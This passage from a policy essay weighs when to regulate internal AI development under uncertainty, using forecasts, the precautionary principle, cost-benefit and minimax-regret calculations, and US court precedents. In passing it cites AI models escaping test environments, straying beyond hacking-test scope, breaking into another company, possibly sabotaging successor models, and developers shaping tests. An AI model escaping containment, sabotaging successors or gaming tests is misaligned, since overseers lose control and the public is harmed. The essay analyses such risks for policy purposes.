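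The last two places in the table are the most debatable. A witness's account that names a model, a date and a log file should count for more than any forecast, because a regulator can check those details. The grade given to a theoretical argument can also change as evidence emerges. Researchers warned for years that AI agents might break out of their test environments, and until 2026 the public had little evidence beyond the argument itself. Other theoretical hazards never materialised, so one successful prediction doesn't show that the others are correct.

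### Are extinction forecasts good enough to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case against acting on forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They first argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them reasons, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability isn't a reason in itself, they say, so forecasters must be able to explain how they arrived at it.

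Tokson, a law professor, replies directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws and prevent most new ones. The objection is fair if the principle is read literally. But a milder version survives, in which a government owes a fuller explanation for a more burdensome restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI. A car insurer can justify a probability from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. In a months-long tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, the median AI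 expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median skilled general forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Tokson thinks the estimates have a stronger basis. A forecaster can break the scenario into parts that do have precedents, such as machines that outperform people at narrow tasks, AI systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species that more capable species wiped out. Multiplying the estimates for the parts gives an estimate for the whole. This helps people see where they disagree, but it barely narrows the range of estimates. If a forecaster can place each of three parts only between 10% and 50%, the product can be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%, which is about as wide as the spread Narayanan and Kapoor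 criticize.

Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence, so a forecaster who exaggerated rare dangers would go undetected.

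Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, above all restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a forecast with no past cases behind it. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be sure that restricting AI is a mistake.

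The argument also applies only to extinction. Containment failures have already happened, and the UK's AI Security Institute has counted how often one model strayed outside the scope of its hacking tests. A regulator who restricted internet access during such tests would be reasoning much as the car insurer does. The figure wouldn't apply to ordinary office use, but it wouldn't need to for a rule that covered only the tests.

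Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a restriction more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They are mostly discussing limits on releasing models. Limits on internal use differ on the second criterion, because a developer is responsible when its own agent breaks into another company. By these criteria, a containment rule that Congress passed after a series of break-ins would hardly be extraordinary. A ban on using AI to build successor models would still rest mostly on anticipated harm.

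Their alternative is resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks through measures such as faster software patching and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restrictions gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best. That is a strong argument against relying on secrecy to keep dangerous skills scarce, but it is less persuasive for hazards inside a company. Patching makes a hospital safer from an escaped model, but not from a hidden loyalty in the software it buys.

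### What would count as empirical evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom cited the need for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That is an extrapolated trend, the third grade in the table, so Newsom was asking for much less than proof of harm. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was already working on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others.

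In a California State Senate press release, Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The release says that leading AI researchers helped to write the bill. He and Newsom could both be right, because they disagreed mainly about what the evidence should be used to decide. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on the cost and size of their training, regardless of their use, so it would have imposed strict standards on basic functions while missing small, dangerous models. A rule about what a model may access inside a company would avoid much of that objection. The evidence has also improved since 2024, when nobody could cite a break-in by an escaped model or METR's measurements of unreleased ones.

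Better measurement wouldn't necessarily answer the objection in Howell (2024), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute. Howell distinguishes risk, where a manager can list the possible outcomes and judge how likely each one is, from uncertainty, where the outcomes can't be listed. Howell argues that generative AI involves uncertainty because the systems are complex and changing, and people use them inside social systems that nobody fully understands. On this view, some harm is inevitable because risk management can't prevent outcomes that nobody can know beforehand. Howell would rather have rules for particular uses, with compensation and insurance for the harm that occurs.

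Insurers need the numbers that Howell says nobody has. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, finds that the usual methods of pricing risk don't work for harms from AI, which limits commercial cover, and proposes government backing like that for nuclear power. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Compensation also does little for the victims of a pandemic. Some precautions don't require a list of possible outcomes. For example, a model with no network connection can't carry out a remote attack, even of a kind that nobody has thought of.

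### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept part of the sceptics' case. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding of a hazard can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. It is also a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the rule will produce the missing facts and a mistaken one adds little more than paperwork.

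They list 15 such measures. Several apply directly to non-public work, including registration of powerful models even if the developer won't release them, internal and independent risk assessments, records of computing use, whistleblower protection, and incident reports. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted versions of several others.

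Casper and colleagues argue for starting with process rules because requiring strong proof of harm before regulating can keep that proof from being produced. Companies do much of the research on AI and publish selectively. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and point out that a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That is a reason to read such calls carefully, but it doesn't refute them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records holds whoever makes it.

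Casper and colleagues answer two remaining objections. The first is that documentation costs money, and they reply that large developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that process rules lead to substantive ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how they think policy ought to work.

The two types of rule overlap. Registration is a process rule, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act backs it by banning unregistered large developers from frontier work. A duty to finish a risk review before using a model internally also blocks that use until the review is done. A rule's type therefore depends on what happens when a company fails to comply or gets a bad result.

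Winter and Bullock use much the same distinction to propose when governments should act. They assume that transformative AI (as significant as the industrial revolution) could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will do, that it will need some form of government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend generously on preparation, including reporting duties, whistleblower protections, model testing, lab security and well-paid technical staff. They describe an abandoned federal reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send one email every few months.

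Libertarians object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the danger and rely on oversight by elected officials. They also leave out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them. Their reply is reasonable for reporting and testing, though elected officials may themselves misuse what an agency learns.

Deciding when to move from preparation to restriction is harder. Bullock's (2026) shorter version of the argument doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree when that moment has come. The moment may also pass before the institutions are ready. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held until the FRONTIER Act's verifiers started work, perhaps in late 2028, the company would make more than three years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, during the wait. Preparing first works only if a government can impose at least temporary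 restrictions in the meantime.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. Winter and Bullock reject a much stricter version, which prohibits any activity that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it safe, because the prohibition may do more harm than the activity. They think the EU's version, which weighs the costs of acting against the costs of not acting, could fit their own proposal. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI invokes this version.

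A third version applies only when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. In that case, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, in which policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this favours regulating AI. But restrictions have worst cases too. Winter and Bullock suggest that research might continue in authoritarian states, or that the world might lack an AI system that could have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. Policymakers therefore have to decide which worst case is worse before they can apply maximin.

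Winter and Bullock also argue that the principle offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it addresses. This is largely true, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict "dangerous AI research" in general. A regulator needs at least a plausible account of how a particular activity leads to a particular harm. The principle then helps with the narrower question of whether to act on that account before anyone has confirmed it. The account is now documented for internet access during hacking tests, while the one for hidden loyalties is specific but still unconfirmed.

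### Two precedents

Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, though nobody had seen this happen. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in June 1976. The rules prohibited a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to laboratories with increasing levels of containment. Some of these experiments used weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

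NIH's rules on recombinant DNA slowed research. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it had no laboratory secure enough to meet the American rules. Genentech made human insulin first, using DNA that chemists had synthesised, which the rules didn't cover. Meanwhile, scientists testing the feared hazard in mice found that the DNA of a tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment.

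This case weakens the argument that governments should wait for evidence before regulating. The NIH acted on a theoretical argument, without probabilities that would have satisfied Narayanan and Kapoor, and its restrictions delayed a new industry by a few years at most. The case is also a reason not to assume that a feared harm is real, because this one mostly wasn't. Containment worked despite Howell's problem of unknown outcomes, and it allowed scientists to do the experiments that showed it was stricter than necessary. The NIH could also loosen the rules without a new law from Congress.

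The regulation of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s would be harder to repeat with AI. The scientists doing that research raised the alarm themselves and published their results, and other laboratories could test the danger. The NIH funded much of the work and could withhold money, though private firms followed its rules only voluntarily. Today private companies do the most advanced AI work, and outsiders can't run experiments on a model they don't have.

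One successful precaution doesn't show how often precaution goes wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a hazard that turned out not to exist. They accepted only four. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no government had regulated, critics had looked at only one of several hazards, or a measure had traded one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

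The counts don't support such a strong conclusion. A case qualified as a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence", 67% or more, that the activity was harmless, which science seldom establishes. The international cancer agency had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Among the settled cases, about 29 were real risks and four were confirmed false alarms, so roughly one in eight was a false alarm. Most of the 88 cases also came from a handful of books and lists by people who thought governments overreacted. The sample may be useful for testing those critics' claims, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of precautionary rules in general.

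Only two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on what companies could sell or how they sold it. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and was slow to allow food irradiation. The other two led to government programmes, one to plant more corn in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return, and the other to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976.

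The swine flu case bears on Winter and Bullock's proposal. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, one member of a federal advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Other officials thought distribution would take too long once people fell ill. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, the epidemic never came, and some people died because of the programme. Waiting would have been the better choice, but the officials had reason to worry about delay, because in the 1957 pandemic massive outbreaks began when only about a quarter of the vaccine had been given out.

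Experts still disagree about whether some past technologies were overregulated. Winter and Bullock give nuclear power as a possible case of harmful overregulation, in which dirtier fuels used in its place caused many early deaths. Hansen and Tickner reply that US utilities were already deferring reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mostly for financial reasons. Regulation may have raised some of the utilities' costs, so the two accounts are compatible.

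### When the company holds the missing evidence

The case for waiting depends on evidence accumulating in the meantime. That is roughly what happened with recombinant DNA, but a company that trains a model privately decides which tests to run and who sees the results. A lack of public evidence of danger is therefore only weak evidence that such a model is safe.

Some facts are unknown to companies and regulators alike. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors*, writes that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knows whether a much more capable model would secretly sabotage its successor, so a law requiring proof either way would demand the impossible. Research and containment are suitable responses to this kind of ignorance. Other facts are hidden only from outsiders, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study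 of its progress. A regulator can require disclosure of such facts and draw conclusions if a company refuses.

How much can be inferred from a company's silence depends on its other reasons for staying silent. Suppose that half of all internal safety reviews find a serious problem, and that companies publish 90% of the reassuring reviews and 20% of the worrying ones. If a company doesn't publish a review, the chance that the review found a problem is about 89%. If trade secrets lead companies to withhold half of the reassuring reviews instead of 10%, the chance falls to about 62%. Confidential reporting to a government office would remove most of the innocent reasons for silence, so a refusal to report would be stronger evidence of a problem. Officials would also know whether anyone had looked for evidence of harm, which would weaken the argument that none exists.

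A rule that restricts AI development only on proof of danger would give developers more reason not to look for it, adding to the incentive that SB 53's summaries already create. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning to firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. If restrictions required proof of danger, a developer that searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, might lose permission to continue, while one that kept no logs would stay unrestricted.

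A legislature can reverse that incentive by restricting untested models by default. For example, a company might have to keep a model off the internet until it had shown an inspector the results of specified tests. The company would then gain by testing, because good results would lift the restriction. This asks less than the strict precautionary principle, since the company has to produce evidence it can get but doesn't have to prove that its model is safe in every respect. The rule would also have to treat faults that a company reports itself more leniently than faults that an inspector finds, or companies would go back to not recording them.

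## Comparing the cost of acting too early with the cost of acting too late

A legislature that restricts AI work too early imposes an unnecessary burden, and one that acts too late lets people suffer harm that a restriction would have reduced. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can forecast a catastrophe reliably, but a government that leaves a model unrestricted is still relying on a guess about how dangerous it is. Legislators can calculate how likely a danger must be to justify a restriction, and how much it is worth spending to find out more.

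### The break-even probability

Suppose a restriction costs C, the danger would cause a loss L if it were real, and the restriction would prevent a share r of that loss. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the restriction prevents p × r × L of loss on average, and costs C either way. It saves more than it costs, on average, when p is higher than the break-even probability:

p* = C / (rL)

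Suppose, hypothetically, that restricting one kind of internal AI work would cost $20 billion in delayed products and abandoned research. The danger would do $1,000 billion of damage if it happened, and the restriction would prevent half of that. The break-even probability is then 20 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 4%. If the restriction would prevent only a tenth of the damage, the break-even probability rises to 20%. In the first case, a regulator only needs to know that the true chance is above 4%, not whether it is 6% or 16%. White House guidance recommends a similar calculation, called threshold analysis, to US agencies that can't put a figure on every benefit.

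The cost depends heavily on how narrow the restriction is. If keeping untested models off the internet cost $1 billion, and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even probability would be 0.2%.

The size of the loss matters just as much. Even if the danger is certain, a $20 billion restriction that prevents half the harm is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed $40 billion. The legal definitions of catastrophic risk start at $1 billion of damage, so a finding that a model meets one can't by itself justify an expensive restriction.

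Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, converts lives to dollars using the figure of about $10 million per life that US policymakers apply elsewhere. At that rate, 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $1,000 billion. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. That result depends on r, which is how well the spending works.

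For a restriction that delays AI development, r depends on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and, for fear of a foreign rival, to delay development by no more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, which uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

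### What a test is worth

If the chance of danger is only 2%, the $20 billion restriction would prevent $10 billion of damage on average, for a net loss of $10 billion. But the government could first inspect the model with a test that catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models.

Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged model has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, about 14%, which is well above the break-even probability. Restricting only the flagged models would cost $2,280 billion and prevent $8,000 billion of damage, an average gain of about $5.7 billion for each of the 1,000 models. Inspecting a model is worthwhile if it costs less than that, even though restricting the models without inspection isn't.

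About six in seven of these restrictions would turn out to be unnecessary. A legislature that judged the rule by counting false alarms would probably repeal it, even though each justified restriction prevents 25 times as much damage as an unnecessary one causes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected losses if the decision-maker used it optimally. The value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information, but it can easily be zero. If the restriction prevented only a tenth of the damage, for example, even a flagged model's 14% chance would be below the 20% needed to justify restricting it, so the government would do the same thing whatever the test found. The value is also zero if the government has no power to restrict the model. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes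 a business that received evaluation results about every two weeks but changed its live system only three times in five months, which suggests that it received findings faster than it made repairs.

An inspection imposes burdens beyond the inspectors' wages. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that inspectors may need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its use. If two tests are about equally informative, the paper classes only the less burdensome one as necessary.

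### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

The calculation so far treats the restriction as a single decision, but a government can lift a restriction later, while a company can't recover stolen weights. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar asymmetry in the use of wild land. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

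The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or leave standing for a while. An owner who waits and learns that the forest is valuable gets 320 by preserving it, against 140 by clearing it. If the forest turns out to be worth little, the owner gets 140 by clearing it and 60 by preserving it. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who clears the forest at once can never get the 320. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from keeping that choice open. It exists only if the owner is uncertain about the forest's value, can't undo the clearing, and will learn something by waiting.

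For AI, this favours a temporary restriction that ends when inspectors finish their work, which is also the reasoning behind waiting periods for new models. If the test in the example required stopping the work, a pause would be worthwhile as long as the pause and the inspection together cost less than $5.7 billion. This value comes from the test, so a pause without testing would not provide it.

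Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions but also can't reverse the warming if they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive now, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This argument depends on AI saving those lives, and because it concerns delaying the whole technology, it has little bearing on whether a test environment should have an internet connection. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Comparing how hard each mistake would be to repair is therefore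 more useful than labelling one irreversible.

Economists also disagree about how general the result is. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes earlier work showing that it can fail when the decision-maker chooses how much to invest instead of whether to invest, but argues that real exceptions are unusual. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers projects where only an irreversible commitment produces new information, so the advantage of waiting can disappear. This possible exception matters for AI because developers learn a good deal about a model by using it.

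*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology in both ways, by expanding it and by letting time pass. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit on how fast the company can expand, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. If the company has private bad news, it may choose to go slower than the limit, and the regulator has no reason to object. The proof doesn't show where to set the limit. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature, since stronger models had not caused significant harm.

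### Choosing without an agreed probability

If legislators can't agree on whether the danger is more or less likely than 4%, they can use minimax regret, a rule that doesn't require that probability. For each possible situation, they calculate each option's regret, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best option for that situation. They then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table uses the same invented figures, in billions of dollars, and averages over the test's errors.

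| Option | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Restrict at once | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inspect, then restrict if flagged | 96 | 2 | 96 |

Minimax regret favours restricting at once here. If the restriction prevented only a tenth of the damage, the rule would favour inspection, whose largest regret would be 16, compared with 80 and 20 for the other two options.

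Planners already use the method. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes its use in infrastructure planning, where one unknown is whether British homes will burn hydrogen for heating. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies it to climate policy when neither the right climate model nor the right weight for future costs is settled.

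Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin, the rule Tokson recommends. Suppose the restriction would prevent only $30 billion of the $1,000 billion loss. Under maximin, officials would spend $20 billion on it, because the worst case becomes slightly less bad. Under minimax regret they wouldn't, because the regret of restricting a safe model ($20 billion) exceeds the regret of leaving a dangerous one alone ($10 billion). *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes another compromise, in which officials take a weighted average of the best and worst cases, so they have to count the benefits they might lose by being cautious.

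A serious flaw of minimax regret is that whoever lists the possible dangers largely decides the result. When the choice is simply whether to restrict, and the danger is either real or not, the rule favours restriction whenever the break-even probability is below 50%. This amounts to giving every listed danger a 50% chance of being real.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes giving each situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, the weights needn't add up to 1. If the safe case has a weight of 1 and the danger a weight of 0.1, the regret of not restricting falls from 480 to 48, which is still more than the regret of 20 from restricting. At a weight of 0.04 it falls to about 19, and the rule no longer favours restriction. Weighting makes the rule less rigid, but the weights are subjective,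 and people who couldn't agree on a probability may not agree on a weight.

### If the figures are wrong

L and r are guesses, and p usually is too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that US insurers have to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, and suggests constructing AI disaster scenarios in similar detail. This would make the guesses more disciplined, but they would still be rough, so it is more useful to change the figures a great deal and see whether the best choice changes. The table starts from a 2% chance of danger and changes one figure at a time. Gains are averages in billions of dollars compared with doing nothing, before subtracting the cost of inspecting.

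| Figure changed | Restrict at once | Restrict only if flagged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | +5.7 | Inspect |
| Restriction costs $1 billion | +9 | +7.9 | Restrict |
| Restriction costs $60 billion | −50 | +1.2 | Inspect |
| Loss is $10,000 billion | +80 | +77.7 | Restrict |
| Restriction prevents a tenth of the loss | −18 | −0.7 | Neither |
| Chance of danger is 0.2% | −19 | −1.2 | Neither |
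| Chance of danger is 10% | +30 | +36.6 | Inspect |

The case for cheap restrictions holds up best when the assumptions change. Even if the $1 billion restriction prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would still gain $1 billion on average. Inspection is also fairly safe. With the original costs and losses, it is better than either restricting at once or doing nothing for any chance of danger between about 0.5% and 16%, which covers the estimates of people who disagree strongly about AI. The case for an expensive restriction without an inspection is weaker. At a 2% chance of danger, it is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $2,000 billion.

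A better forecast of the danger doesn't help much if a restriction would prevent little of the harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) found something similar when comparing ways for a company to divide its chips. Scaling the assumed chance of catastrophe changed the level of risk but not which policies did better, as long as a pause would remove the same proportion of the risk. Legislators might therefore learn more from asking what a restriction would prevent than from arguing about the chance of disaster.

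### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even formula can justify almost anything if the loss entered is large enough. If the loss were a million times larger than in the example, the break-even probability would be one in 25 million, and nobody could show that the real chance was lower. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* criticises a related idea from the American war on terror, the One Per Cent Doctrine, which required officials to respond to the smallest significant chance of a catastrophe as if it had happened. The formula is more demanding than the doctrine because it counts the cost of the response and how much harm it prevents, but those terms no longer matter if the loss is unlimited.

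Governments can make part of this comparison by valuing losses as they do in other policy areas. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

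A restriction might also make some other catastrophe more likely, as Winter and Bullock warn. If a ban removes a one-in-a-million danger and adds another of the same size, the total risk is unchanged. For probabilities that small, nobody can tell which effect is larger, so the formula is useful only for dangers that have a known mechanism and a probability someone can at least roughly bound.

### When the company shapes the test

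The example assumes that the company tests its model honestly, but a company may choose the questions, train the model on similar ones, or stop testing when the results are good. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that tying decisions to estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

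How much a company's influence over the test matters depends on what a good result allows the company to do. In the original example, a model stays unrestricted unless the test flags it. If the company's influence reduced the share of real dangers the test caught from 80% to 40%, the gain would fall from $5.7 billion to $1.9 billion. The gain would disappear only if the test caught less than about 20%.

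A rule that restricts models by default and lifts the restriction on those that pass a test is much easier to abuse. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, high enough to justify the restriction. A clean result from the honest test would cut the chance to 2.4%, so officials could reasonably lift the restriction. Using the test would gain them $6.6 billion on average. If the test really caught only 20% of dangers, a clean result would leave the chance at about 9%, and officials who trusted it would lose about $22 billion on average compared with keeping the restriction.

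A regulator that restricts untested models by default should therefore choose the tests itself and check how much they miss. Inspectors could estimate what the tests miss by planting known faults in copies of a model and counting how many they find.

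## What courts require when the evidence is uncertain

A developer that objects to a restriction can ask a court to block it. For a rule made by a US agency, judges mainly ask whether Congress gave the agency the power to make it, and whether the agency used the evidence to explain why it chose that rule. Judges won't recalculate the break-even probability. They also limit what officials can do to get the evidence.

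### Acting before anyone has proved harm

The leading American judgment on regulating before harm is proven concerns leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous in high doses, but nobody had proved that lead from car exhaust made people ill. Proof was difficult because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and because everyone breathed exhaust, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

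In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set the rule aside, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so "endanger" in the statute can't mean actual harm. He also rejected the companies' argument that the harm must at least be probable. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can justify regulation. This is close to the logic of the break-even formula, though the court didn't ask the EPA for figures.

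Wright allowed the EPA to rely on trends, suspected relationships and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses". METR's measurements of faster progress at Anthropic would probably qualify as a trend. An argument about secret seizures of power, with no data behind it, would be much closer to a guess.

The EPA's rule was easier to uphold because it was mild. Wright noted that the agency had ordered a gradual cut, not a ban. In an earlier case about asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior, judges had accepted an unproved medical theory as enough to show danger, but gave the mining company a reasonable time to stop dumping. Wright's court also let the EPA consider lead from exhaust together with the lead people got from other sources. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to assess a model's permissions together rather than one at a time.

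A statute's wording can matter a great deal. Another section of the Clean Air Act used "adverse effect", which the court read as requiring actual harm, because a finding under that section set off expensive duties nationwide. This route is also slow. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead, and the final ruling came five years later.

### A risk large enough to matter

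The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, went further than the EPA and lost in court. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, but mostly at much higher levels. OSHA relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as companies could manage. It estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and that 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene.

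In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit left workers at significant risk.

An agency can meet this test even if the harm itself is unlikely. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from petrol fumes significant. Suppose an agency sets its line at one in a thousand, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the true chance is above that line. The agency has met its burden, even though it expects almost every exposed worker to be unharmed. Stevens also allowed cautious assumptions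 if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them.

Only three justices signed that part of the opinion, although OSHA and later courts adopted the significant-risk test. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, added that an agency could rely on expert opinion when no known method could quantify the risk. That helps an AI regulator, since nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a model will sabotage its successor.

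An agency that presumed every unreleased model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would repeat OSHA's mistake. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted the burden of proof to industry in some laws on toxic substances, but not in OSHA's statute. A default restriction on untested models is therefore much safer from legal challenge if Congress writes it into the statute.

Rules that only gather information need less supporting evidence. Stevens wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even for workers exposed to less than the limit, to check whether it had set the limit correctly. OSHA later did something similar in cottonseed mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the agency found too little evidence to justify a lower dust limit there, but medical experts unanimously recommended health checks, partly to gather better evidence. The D.C. Circuit upheld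 the health checks. This gives legal support to Casper and colleagues' view that weak evidence is a reason to start with process rules.

### Predictions and missing data

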